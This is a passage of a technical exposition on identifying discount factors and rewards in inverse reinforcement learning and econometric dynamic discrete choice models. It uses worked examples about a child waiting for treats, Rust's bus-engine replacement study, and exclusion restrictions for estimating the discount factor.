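There are now three ambiguities. The analyst can multiply the rewards and the temperature by the same number, shape the rewards while keeping γ fixed, or change γ and adjust the rewards to compensate. In every row below, the model predicts that the child waits 69.0% of the time when the larger treat is one period away. The last column gives the probability that the child would choose the larger treat if both were available immediately.

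| Setting | γ | λ | Small treat | Waiting | Larger treat | Larger treat chosen if both are immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 73.1% |
| Rewards and temperature scaled up | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 73.1% |
| Shaped, same γ | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 3 | 88.1% |
| Lower γ, waiting pays | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 73.1% |
| Lower γ, larger treat worth more | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 93.1% |
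| Log-policy reward | any | 1 | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | 76.3% |

Scaling the rewards doesn't change the predicted choices as long as the noise stays in proportion to the rewards. Setting λ = 1 removes this ambiguity but not the others.

Shaping matters when the consequences of actions change, as they do when the larger treat becomes available at once, but not when the analyst only removes an option. *Efficient Inference* lists the effect of such a removal among the questions an analyst can answer without knowing the true reward. All the rewards compatible with a given γ imply the same new behaviour, so the analyst can use the log-policy reward. The same reward also gives the correct difference in value between two policies in the original environment, because shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount.

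These guarantees require the agent's true discount factor, as the two-period version of the waiting example shows. A child with γ = 0.9 who can also take the small treat halfway waits at the start 72.2% of the time, and the halfway point has a soft value of 2.17. A child with γ′ = 0.5 makes the same choices if waiting gives a reward of (0.9 − 0.5) × 2.17 = 0.87 at the start and (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.80 halfway.

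Removing the halfway option forces a child who starts waiting to continue. The first child then waits 65.0% of the time, and any shaped version of its rewards gives the same figure. For the second child, the halfway point is now worth 0.80 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.80, so waiting at the start is worth 0.87 + 0.5 × 1.80 = 1.77. The log-odds are 0.77, and this child waits 68.3% of the time. An equivalent child with γ′ = 0 would still wait 72.2% of the time, because it ignores the loss of a later option. The three children were indistinguishable before the change, so an analyst who guessed the wrong discount factor would mispredict the effect of removing a single option.

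### The econometric originals

Economists established the core of this result well before inverse reinforcement learning. Manski observed in 1993 that any dynamic model of discrete choice is observationally equivalent to a static one with a discount factor of zero. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) cite him for the general point that analysts cannot identify the discount factor and the payoffs together without restricting the form of the payoffs. In this notation, Manski's static model is the case γ′ = 0, with reward r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a], which adds the discounted expected value of the future to the present reward.

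Rust showed in a 1994 chapter that a broad class of changes to the utility function leaves the solution of a stationary, infinite-horizon choice model unchanged. Lemma 3.3 of that chapter and Proposition 2 of a later paper by Magnac and Thesmar are the standard citations for the result that the discount factor is not identified, and Abbring and Daljord (2020) also cite them.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, went further and worked out exactly how much the data cannot determine. They use a two-period model and say the argument extends to any finite number of periods. Their agent has payoff shocks that the analyst can't see, and they note that Rust's proof does not apply to this model. The shocks need not have a Gumbel distribution, so the result covers more than softmax choices.

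Magnac and Thesmar treat one option as a reference. They prove that once the analyst picks a discount factor, a distribution for the shocks, and the reference option's current payoffs and future values, exactly one set of payoffs for the remaining options fits the observed choices. This holds for any picks, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which picks are correct.

The proof constructs the payoffs. The choice probabilities and the shock distribution determine how much better or worse each option is than the reference. For softmax, this difference is the log-odds. Adding the assumed value of the reference option in the second period gives the expected value of the future after each first-period choice. The analyst multiplies this expected value by the chosen discount factor and subtracts the result from the value of each option to get the payoff. The calculation works for any discount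 factor.

The reference option's unknown payoff in each state corresponds to Cao and colleagues' free number v(s). Economists usually remove this freedom by fixing the reference option's payoff, often at zero, but γ remains free.

In a one-shot choice, the log-odds equal the difference between two options' payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar point out that even these differences are no longer identifiable in a dynamic model. With γ and the shock distribution given, the data determine only the difference in value between two plans. One plan takes a given option now and the reference option next period, while the other takes the reference option in both periods. Both plans continue optimally afterward. The difference in value includes any effect of the first choice on the second period's payoff.

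They also examine two common modelling assumptions. The first is that some choice, such as retirement, is permanent, so the agent decides nothing afterwards. They show that this assumption gives no information about the payoffs, although the analyst can test it. The second is that the analyst knows the agent's values at a final date. They show that this is far from enough to solve the problem, because the reference option's payoffs remain undetermined in every earlier period.

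Cao and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about deadlines because they assume that rewards stay the same over time. Magnac and Thesmar include the date among their state variables, so their payoffs can change between periods. With constant rewards, the last choice before a deadline depends only on the immediate reward and the known final reward. Earlier choices depend on the same immediate rewards and on the value of the future, so comparing choices made at different dates helps to separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant under two conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state by a common date before the deadline, and its possible action sequences must differ enough in the discounted time it spends in each state. But the proof takes γ as known, and the analyst needs many recordings that run up to the deadline instead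 of one long recording.

Recent restatements also hold γ fixed. Kang (2026) states that two bounded rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by shaping, and credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. *Efficient Inference* describes the same set of rewards and notes that the likelihood has no unique maximum over it. Ambiguity about γ adds to this ambiguity about the reward.

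### Why the likelihood stays flat

Two equivalent settings give every recorded choice the same probability, so their log-likelihoods are equal for every possible recording, even a short or unrepresentative one. An analyst who finds the best rewards separately for each value of γ therefore gets the same maximum log-likelihood every time.

If the child waits in 690 of 1,000 trials, the log-likelihood is −619.1 at γ = 0.9 and R = 2, and also at γ = 0.5 and R = 3.6. A child with γ = 0.6 and R = 2 who gets nothing from waiting would wait only 55.0% of the time, giving a log-likelihood of −660.1. With a million trials and the same waiting rate, the gap between the first two settings and the third grows from 41 to about 41,000, but the first two still have equal log-likelihoods. More data make the estimate of γR more precise but don't help distinguish between points on the curve γR = 1.8.

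The flatness also affects the matrix J, which determines the precision of maximum likelihood estimates. With r fixed at 1 and the reward for waiting at 0, only γ and R are left to estimate. The derivative of the log-odds γR − 1 is R = 2 with respect to γ and γ = 0.9 with respect to R. J, the information from one choice, is therefore p(1−p) = 0.214 times the matrix with rows (4, 1.8) and (1.8, 0.81). That matrix has determinant 4 × 0.81 − 1.8² = 0, so J has no inverse, and the formula J⁻¹/n gives no finite standard error for γ or R at any sample size.

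An optimiser will still return an answer. Gradient ascent with very small steps goes from γ = 0.5 and R = 2 to γ = 0.85 and R = 2.12. From γ = 0.5 and R = 3, it goes to γ = 0.60 and R = 3.02. Both endpoints maximise the likelihood, and they differ only because the starting values did. Newey and McFadden advise trying several starting points and keeping the best result. This can reveal the problem here, but it gives no basis for choosing between endpoints that fit equally well.

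Adding a prior over γ and the rewards does not help the data distinguish equivalent settings either. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two settings by the ratio of their likelihoods, which is 1 when the settings are equivalent. If the analyst thought γ = 0.9 with R = 2 was three times as plausible as γ = 0.5 with R = 3.6 before seeing the child, the odds are still three to one after a million trials. The data can make the estimate of γ look more precise by ruling out combinations of γ and R away from the curve, but where the estimate falls on the curve depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about the rewards.

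## Fixing the discount factor in advance

Because the likelihood does not identify the discount factor γ, many analysts fix its value before estimating anything else. Rawat and Rust note that economists often treat γ as known and only sometimes estimate it.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

John Rust's 1987 study, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, was one of the first to fit a dynamic discrete choice model to real data. It models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An old engine costs more to run and may break down, losing the company passengers, but replacing it requires a large immediate payment.

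Rust had ten years of monthly records of mileage and engine replacements for 104 buses. The state in his model is the mileage since the last replacement, in bands of 5,000 miles, and Gumbel shocks represent whatever Zurcher knew about a bus that the records omit. Replacing the engine costs a fixed amount C and returns the mileage to zero. Keeping it costs an amount that, in the version described here, rises linearly with mileage, starting from zero for a new engine. C and the slope of this line describe Zurcher's preferences. For each trial pair of values, the computer solves the soft Bellman equation and evaluates the likelihood of the recorded decisions.

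Rust fixed γ at 0.9999 per month. At that value, a dollar saved a year from now is worth 99.9 cents today, so the modelled Zurcher hardly discounts future costs. An interest rate of 10% a year would imply a monthly γ of about 0.992.

Rust did not estimate γ because he could not get a precise value from the data. He attributed this to γ being almost collinear with the replacement cost C. A higher γ gives more weight to the future savings from a new engine, and a higher C offsets them.

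The model's structure helps explain the difficulty. If Zurcher replaces an engine that is already new, nothing changes except that he pays C. The log-odds of doing so are −C for any γ, so C could be estimated directly from how often he replaces new engines. But at Rust's estimate of C, such replacements would happen about once in 17,000 months, and Rust had only about 8,000 monthly records. The information about C therefore comes from older engines, where the decision also depends on γ.

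Rust also fitted a myopic model with γ = 0, in which Zurcher compares only this month's costs. The costs below are in units of noise, and the log-likelihoods cover both decisions and mileage.

| Model | γ | Replacement cost C | Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | 0.9999 | 9.76 | 0.0026 | −6,055.3 |
| Myopic | 0 | 7.31 | 0.0703 | −6,061.6 |

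Twice the gap in log-likelihood is 12.8. A gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand samples if Zurcher were myopic, so Rust rejected myopia. The evidence was weaker when he split the buses into two groups, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05.

The two models fit almost equally well, but estimated running costs rise 27 times as fast with mileage in the myopic model. This is because a myopic Zurcher ignores future savings and would replace an engine only if its running cost that month were high.

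The rejection of myopia also depends on the assumption that running cost rises linearly with mileage. If the running cost could take any value in each mileage band, a myopic model that set it to C plus the log-odds of replacement would reproduce every choice probability exactly, as the non-identification theorems imply.

### Fixing the reward of one action in each state

Fixing γ alone does not determine the rewards, because shaping can still change them without changing the choice probabilities. In the waiting example, with γ = 0.9 and a small treat worth 1, the same choices fit a child who is indifferent to waiting and values the larger treat at 2, or a child who gets 0.9 from waiting and values the larger treat at 1.

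Rawat and Rust describe the usual remedy, which is to fix the reward of one reference action (their "anchor action") in every state. This leaves as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities.

To see that the solution is unique, let a₀ be the reference action in state s. Under softmax with λ = 1, log π(a₀|s) equals Q(s,a₀) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a₀].

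The only unknown here is V. Each state gives one linear equation, and the system has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The other rewards then follow from Cao and colleagues' formula, in which the reference rewards now determine the previously free function v. The analyst also needs to know the distribution of the shocks. If it isn't Gumbel, a different function of the choice probabilities replaces the logarithm.

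In the waiting example, taking the small treat can be the reference action at the start, with a reward of 1. When the larger treat arrives, the child has only one action, so it must be the reference action there, and the analyst might fix its reward at 2. The soft value at the start is 1 − log 0.310 = 2.17, and the reward for waiting is log 0.690 + 2.17 − 2γ = 1.8 − 2γ. Each discount factor now gives exactly one reward for waiting, which is 0 if γ = 0.9, 0.8 if γ = 0.5 and 1.8 if γ = 0.

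The reference rewards are substantive assumptions that the fit can't test. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with wrong reference rewards still reproduces the observed policy perfectly, but its estimated rewards are wrong and its predictions for new conditions may be wrong too. Suppose the analyst has the right γ of 0.9 but fixes the larger treat at 2.5 instead of 2. The estimated reward for waiting is then −0.45, and the model still predicts a waiting rate of 69.0%. But it also predicts that the child would choose the larger treat 81.8% of the time if both were available immediately, when the true figure is 73.1%.

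Another option is to assume that the rewards follow a formula with few parameters, as Rust did with running costs. This let him estimate the replacement cost instead of setting it in advance, but his estimates depend on the formula he chose.

### Known payoffs and an unknown discount factor

An analyst who knows the rewards can instead fix them and estimate γ. Rawat and Rust give a related example from tennis, in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) assume that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the rewards fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can infer how servers believe each serve affects their chances of winning.

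In the waiting example, suppose the analyst knows that the treats are worth 1 and 2 and that waiting has no reward of its own. A waiting rate of 69.0% means log-odds of 0.8, so 2γ − 1 = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. If the child waits in 690 of 1,000 trials, the standard error of this estimate is 0.034, which gives a 95% interval from 0.83 to 0.97. The interval shrinks towards the true value as trials accumulate, so maximum likelihood is consistent here.

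The analyst must know the payoffs in units of the child's noise, which is much harder than knowing the size of the treats. Suppose the analyst knows only that the large treat is worth twice as much as the small one. The log-odds of waiting are then k(2γ − 1), where k is the unknown value of the small treat in those units. A child with k = 1 and γ = 0.9 waits exactly as often as a child with k = 4 and γ = 0.6.

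An error in the assumed payoffs also causes an error in the estimate of γ. Suppose the larger treat is worth 2. If the analyst assumes it is worth 2.5, the estimate is 0.72, and if the analyst assumes 1.5, the estimate is 1.2. The analyst can detect the second error because γ cannot exceed 1.

Even when the payoffs are known, the choices may fit more than one discount factor. Suppose a child can accept or refuse a cake that arrives next period, is worth 3, and causes a stomach ache worth −2.5 one period later. If refusing is worth nothing, the log-odds of accepting are 3γ − 2.5γ². They equal 0.675 at both γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, because a more impatient child discounts the cake heavily but the stomach ache even more.

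### What a wrong value costs

The three solutions found above, in which waiting is worth 1.8 − 2γ, give the same predictions for everything observed so far but can give different predictions when a payoff changes.

| Setting (r = 1, R = 2) | Waits now | Waits if the small treat doubles to 2 | Waits if the larger treat doubles to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, waiting worth 0 | 69.0% | 45.0% | 93.1% |
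| γ = 0.5, waiting worth 0.8 | 69.0% | 45.0% | 85.8% |
| γ = 0, waiting worth 1.8 | 69.0% | 45.0% | 69.0% |

Doubling the larger treat adds 2 to a reward that arrives one period later, so the log-odds of waiting rise by 2γ. For the patient child, whose γ is 0.9, this cuts the rate of taking the small treat from 31.0% to 6.9%. The child with γ = 0 doesn't respond, because it waits only because it enjoys waiting. An analyst who fixed γ at 0 for the patient child would wrongly predict no response.

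Doubling the small treat lowers the log-odds by 1 in all three settings because that reward arrives immediately, so a wrong γ does not affect this prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust cite, find that important classes of predictions can still be determined when the data do not determine the model. An analyst can get a first idea of whether a prediction depends on γ by repeating the whole calculation with several values. If the answers differ as much as in the last column, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed discount factor.

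### Reusing a reward under another discount function

The agent may also not discount exponentially, in which case no single γ is correct. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Behavioural scientists have long argued that it describes people and other animals better than γ^t does.

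Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what we can infer about such agents from their behaviour. They write the weight on a reward t periods away as a general discount function d(t), with d(0) = 1. Preferences stay consistent over time only if d(t) is exponential.

They illustrate the problem with a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one period later gives −16, and the benefit one period after that gives 30. With weights 1/(1 + t), the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so it looks worthwhile. One period after joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

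The model must therefore specify how the agent deals with its own change of mind. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent joins without foreseeing the change and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never joins. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each. They prove that the policy of a naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward up to a modified form of shaping, and they leave open exactly how far a resolute agent's policy determines it.

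Their broadest theorem concerns an analyst who learns a reward from one agent and uses it to compute the behaviour of another. The environment must be episodic, meaning that every path ends within a fixed number of steps, and the agent's choice of action must affect the probability that at least one non-terminal state comes next. The first agent discounts by d₁ and the second by d₂, and each may be resolute, naive or sophisticated, at any temperature. If d₁(1) differs from d₂(1), then for every reward function there is another that gives the first agent the same policy but the second a different one. Similarly, if d₁(1) differs from γ, the two rewards have different optimal policies for an agent that maximises perfectly with discount factor γ.

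The waiting example satisfies these conditions. With γ = 0.9, a child for whom waiting is worth 0 and the larger treat 2 behaves like a child for whom waiting is worth −0.9 and the larger treat 3. The two reward changes that make up the shaping cancel only at this discount factor. If the analyst gives both reward functions to an agent with γ = 0.6, the log-odds of waiting are 0.2 under the first and −0.1 under the second, so a perfect maximiser would wait under the first and take the small treat under the second.

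The theorem does not apply when the two functions agree after one period. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/9 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 both give a weight of 0.9 after one period, but after two periods the weights are 0.818 and 0.81, respectively. A second theorem covers such cases with a weaker conclusion. If the two functions differ at any delay up to the number of states minus one, the same problem arises in at least one episodic environment.

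Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to characterise the preferences of people who discount non-exponentially. This conclusion applies when the analyst has no other information about the rewards. Both theorems allow any reward function, and an analyst who correctly fixes a reference reward in every state would rule out the shaped alternatives.

The theorems also assume that the analyst interprets the first agent's behaviour correctly. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the case in which the analyst infers the reward with the wrong discount function. For example, suppose a hyperbolic child with k = 1 values the treats at 1 and 4 and gets no reward from the waiting itself. For a wait of one period, the log-odds of waiting are 4/2 − 1 = 1. An analyst who knows the payoffs and assumes exponential discounting would fit these log-odds exactly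 with γ = 0.5. For a committed wait of two periods, that model predicts that the child waits 50.0% of the time, but the actual rate is 58.3%.

### Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) argues that a γ different from the agent's own, so far treated here as a source of error, can be an advantage when demonstrations are scarce. The goal is to imitate an expert in states the demonstrations don't cover.

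Their expert is a perfect maximiser with reward R₀ and discount factor γ₀, not a softmax agent. From N of its state-action pairs, the analyst learns a reward and an "effective" discount factor γ̂, and then computes the best policy for that pair. The loss is the value this policy gives up relative to the expert's, measured with the true reward and γ₀ in the state where the gap is largest. Xu and colleagues derive the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

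loss ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²] √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ̂ for some reward in the class they consider. The first term reflects errors in the learned reward. It shrinks with more demonstrations but grows with γ̂, because these errors affect more decisions when the planner looks further ahead. The second term reflects the loss from planning with too short a horizon, and it vanishes when γ̂ = γ₀. An intermediate γ̂ can therefore give the smallest total.

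Xu and colleagues add that |Π| grows with γ̂, so a shorter horizon limits overfitting by leaving fewer policies to choose from. For rewards that give each state a single action with the highest immediate reward, they prove that |Π| is 1 at γ̂ = 0 and can reach at least |S|(k − 1)^(|S|−1) as γ̂ approaches 1, where k is the number of actions.

This condition is too weak for the stated result. For any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for any other action gives each state a single best immediate action and makes the policy optimal at every discount factor. The class therefore contains every deterministic policy, even at γ̂ = 0. The proofs assume that the best immediate action in each state is the same for all the rewards in the class, but an analyst learning rewards from scratch doesn't know which action that is. Without this assumption, |Π| no longer depends on γ̂,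 although the factor 1/(1 − γ̂)² still gives a reason to prefer a shorter horizon.

The bound is also very loose at realistic sample sizes. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max, but for 100 states, 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is above 99 R_max for every γ̂, even if |Π| = 1. The case for a smaller γ therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four tasks with γ₀ = 0.99. The first algorithm finds rewards by linear programming. The second is a maximum entropy method, for which they varied the planning horizon instead of γ. Two of the tasks were grids with rewarding goals, one with 100 states and 4 goals and a harder one with 225 states and 6 goals. In the other two tasks, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and non-linearly in the other.

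They chose γ̂ by cross-validation. For each dataset, they drew 20 candidate values uniformly between 0 and 0.99, learned a reward for each from 80% of the demonstrations, and kept the candidate that made the fewest wrong predictions on the remaining 20%. They repeated this in 10 random environments per task and counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

The best γ̂ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data, and the best horizon for the maximum entropy method was also shorter than the true one. With few demonstrations, the number of errors typically fell as γ̂ rose to an intermediate value, then increased sharply. Choosing γ̂ by cross-validation worked almost as well as using an oracle that could check predictions in every state, and it led to clearly fewer errors than using the true discount factor of 0.99. This comparison matters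 because the search could only return values below 0.99.

More data shrink only the first term of the bound, so the γ̂ that minimises the bound should rise steadily with N. In the experiments, however, the best γ̂ started high, fell sharply and then rose again. Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting value to the need to extrapolate from a handful of observed states to their neighbours, which requires looking ahead. This is plausible, but the first term of the bound does not account for this benefit of long horizons.

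### Why good predictions do not measure patience

These experiments support using a smaller γ for imitation, but they also show that the selected value doesn't measure the expert's patience. The expert's discount factor was 0.99 throughout, yet the value that gave the best imitation was always lower. Taking that value as an estimate would understate how much the expert cared about the future. Xu and colleagues call γ̂ an effective discount factor and judge it by the policy it produces, rather than as an estimate of the expert's patience.

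For a softmax agent with unrestricted rewards, cross-validation can't favour one discount factor over another, because the best-fitting rewards at every γ make the same predictions for the held-out trials. If the scores differ in practice, the cause must be restrictions on the rewards or how the algorithm selects among rewards that fit equally well. For example, the maximum entropy method in the experiments requires rewards to be linear in the features of a state.

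Held-out trials come from the same environment as the trials used for fitting, so they test only whether the model predicts behaviour there. They could not distinguish the child with γ = 0.9 from the child with γ = 0, although the first would wait for a doubled treat 93.1% of the time and the second 69.0%.

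## Varying the delay while present rewards stay the same

A child with γ = 0.9 who is indifferent to waiting and a child with γ = 0 who enjoys it both wait 69.0% of the time when the larger treat is always one period away. If the delay grows to two periods, the first child waits 65.0% of the time, while the second, who ignores the future, still waits 69.0% of the time. The longer delay reduces the discounted value of the larger treat without changing present rewards, so any change in behaviour reflects how much the child cares about the future.

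This argument needs an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that some variable, here the delay, changes the agent's future prospects but not its present reward.

### Three delays

Suppose an experimenter offers the larger treat after a delay d of one, two or three periods, and the child commits to its choice at the start. With γ = 0.9, R = 2 and r = 1, the log-odds of waiting, γ^d R − r, are 0.8, 0.62 and 0.458, so the child waits 69.0%, 65.0% and 61.3% of the time.

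An analyst who knows only these three numbers can recover all three parameters. Subtracting each log-odds from the previous one removes r:

γR(1 − γ) = 0.8 − 0.62 = 0.18,

γ²R(1 − γ) = 0.62 − 0.458 = 0.162.

The second difference is γ times the first, so γ = 0.162/0.18 = 0.9. The first difference then gives R = 0.18/(0.9 × 0.1) = 2, and the first log-odds give r = 0.9 × 2 − 0.8 = 1.

The temperature also cancels from the ratio, because more noise shrinks both differences in the same proportion. The analyst can therefore estimate γ without knowing what the treats are worth in units of noise. Needing this value was the main obstacle when the payoffs had to be known in advance. Maximum likelihood is consistent here, but the estimate of γ is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences.

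The method fails if the child's choices don't change with the delay. Both differences are then zero, and the child may be ignoring the future or may place no value on the larger treat.

### Two delays and two answers

Now suppose the analyst knows that R = 2 but not r, and sees only the first two delays. There are two unknowns and two log-odds, so a unique answer seems likely. But the difference between the log-odds gives

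2γ(1 − γ) = 0.18,

which is a quadratic equation with solutions γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. The first implies r = 1 and the second r = −0.6. Both children wait 69.0% of the time for one period and 65.0% of the time for two.

The quadratic arises because an extra period of delay matters little to both very patient and very impatient children. A very patient child hardly minds the extra wait, while a very impatient child barely values the larger treat even when it is only one period away. The effect of the extra period is largest at γ = 0.5.

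If the analyst assumes that the small treat isn't unpleasant, r must be positive, which excludes γ = 0.1. Observing choices at a third delay would also distinguish the two values of γ. The child with γ = 0.1 would have log-odds of 0.002 + 0.6 = 0.602 and wait 64.6% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the child with γ = 0.9.

### One equation for the discount factor

Abbring and Daljord (2019) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, in general, one exclusion restriction gives one equation whose only unknown is γ, and that this equation can have several solutions.

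They start by fixing the reward of a reference action a₀ at zero in every state. As before, this determines the soft value for any given γ. Let m(s) = −log π(a₀|s), which the analyst observes, and let P₀ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes a₀. Stacking the states into vectors gives V = m + γP₀V, so

V = (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m.

The log-odds of another action a over a₀ in state s are

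ℓ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a₀]).

The exclusion restriction is that a has the same reward in two states, r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a). Subtracting the log-odds in s₂ from those in s₁ removes this reward and leaves

ℓ(s₁,a) − ℓ(s₂,a) = γ D (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m,

where D is the row vector P(·|s₁,a) − P(·|s₁,a₀) − P(·|s₂,a) + P(·|s₂,a₀). It describes how the effect of choosing a instead of a₀ on the next state differs between s₁ and s₂. The left side is the observed difference in behaviour, and everything on the right except γ comes from the data. The method also works if the two rewards differ by a known amount, or if the restriction compares two different actions.

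The restriction constrains γ only through this equation. For any γ, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the observed choices, and those rewards satisfy the restriction if and only if γ solves the equation.

To see why the solutions are isolated, expand the inverse:

γDm + γ²DP₀m + γ³DP₀²m + ….

This power series converges for γ below 1. Unless it is constant, the points where it takes a given value can't cluster around any point inside its range of convergence, so there are finitely many solutions below any limit short of 1, such as 0.99. Abbring and Daljord exclude the constant case by requiring that the observed difference in log-odds or the first coefficient, Dm, be nonzero.

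Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, give a bound on the number of solutions that also covers values of γ close to 1. With J states, multiplying the equation by the determinant of I − γP₀ gives a polynomial equation in γ of degree at most J. One root is always γ = 1, which is not an admissible discount factor, so at most J − 1 solutions remain.

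The right side of the equation is γ times a difference in future value that also depends on γ. The same response can therefore come from an agent with a low γ and a large difference in future value, or from one with a high γ and a small difference. In the example with two delays, the difference is 2(1 − γ), which is 1.8 at γ = 0.1 and 0.2 at γ = 0.9, so the right side is 0.18 in both cases.

### Examples with one solution and with two

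Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions. The agent takes the non-reference action 50% of the time in the first state and 49% in the second, a difference in log-odds of 0.04. If the action's reward is the same in both states, these choices are consistent with either a γ of 0.34 and a reward of about 0.08, or a γ of 0.95 and a reward of about 0.28.

Other examples have only one solution. In a simplified model of women's labour supply, a worker is a novice, a learner or seasoned. The reward for working is −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers, and the true discount factor γ is 0.8. Novices work 44% of the time and learners 56%, although both get the same immediate reward for working. Learners work more often because working gives them a 75% chance of becoming seasoned by the next period, and they may lose experience if they don't work.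 The right side of the equation rises steadily with γ in this model, so only γ = 0.8 matches the observed difference.

The solution is also unique when the reference action erases the effects of earlier choices. Replacing a bus engine does this, because it resets the mileage to zero whatever the superintendent did the month before. All terms of the series after the first then vanish, so the equation is linear in γ. If erasing these effects takes ρ periods of the reference action, the equation has at most ρ solutions.

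Magnac and Thesmar had already found a restriction that always makes the equation linear. It requires their two plans, which start with a and a₀ and both continue with a₀, to differ in value by the same amount in both states. Abbring and Daljord object that this difference includes future payoffs, which makes the assumption hard to judge in practice. They add that applied researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's uniqueness result while restricting only present rewards.

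A second exclusion restriction can eliminate false solutions. In an example where the true discount factor is 0.90, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90, and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both.

Finding the common solution is harder with estimated choice probabilities. Abbring and Daljord perturb the probabilities in this example so slightly that they are unchanged when rounded to two decimals. The first equation now has solutions at 0.16 and 0.91, and the second at 0.25 and 0.68, so the closest pair, 0.16 and 0.25, is near the wrong value. Abbring and Daljord recommend reporting every γ that comes close enough to satisfying both equations. With an illustrative cutoff, these values form two intervals, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. With more data, the lower interval disappears and the upper one shrinks to 0.90.

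### Testing the restriction

Without restrictions on the rewards, the model fits any choice probabilities, so it can't be rejected using data. With an exclusion restriction it can be, because the equation for the discount factor may have no solution between 0 and 1. In the three-state example where discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, suppose the agent takes the action 48% of the time in the second state instead of 49%. The difference in log-odds doubles to 0.08, which is more than any discount factor can produce. The analyst would have to reject the restriction or some other part of the model.

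Abbring and Daljord suggest solving the equation without restricting γ to the permitted range, then testing whether the true value lies in that range. For the child with R = 2 and unknown r, the log-odds should drop by 2γ(1 − γ) between the first two delays. This can't exceed 0.5, so a larger drop would be evidence against the assumptions. With several restrictions, the analyst can also check whether their equations share a solution.

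A false restriction can still pass such a test. It may have a solution, and the rewards implied by that solution reproduce the observed choices perfectly.

The example with three delays has three unknowns and three log-odds, so it offers little to test beyond whether the estimated γ lies between 0 and 1. A fourth delay makes it possible to test exponential discounting, which requires the ratio of successive differences in log-odds to stay constant. For example, the hyperbolic child who values the treats at 1 and 4 and discounts by 1/(1 + t) has log-odds of 1, 0.333, 0 and −0.2 at delays of one to four periods. The ratios of successive differences are 0.5 and 0.6, so no single γ fits.

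### When waiting is unpleasant

The delay may affect more than when the child gets the treat. A child who has to sit in an empty room might find the wait boring, and whether this biases the estimate of γ depends on how the boredom varies with the delay.

If choosing to wait carries a fixed penalty of 0.3 at every delay, the penalty lowers all three log-odds equally and cancels from their differences, so the estimates of γ and R are still correct. The estimate of r is 1.3 instead of 1, because the data determine only the difference between the reward for taking the small treat and the reward for choosing to wait.

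A constant cost c in every period of the wait also leaves the estimate of γ unchanged. The discounted cost of waiting d periods is c(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), so the log-odds are

γ^d [R + c/(1 − γ)] − [r + c/(1 − γ)].

These have the same form as before, but with larger rewards. If c = 0.1, the analyst correctly estimates γ = 0.9 but concludes that the treats are worth 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. The analyst would then overestimate by 50% the effect of doubling the larger treat.

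Boredom that grows during the wait distorts the estimates more. Suppose the first period of waiting carries no penalty, the second a penalty of 0.02 and the third a penalty of 0.04. The log-odds become 0.8, 0.602 and 0.408, and the ratio of the second drop to the first is 0.98. The analyst would conclude that the child is far more patient than it is, and would estimate the treats to be worth about 11 and 10. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the three waiting rates alone.

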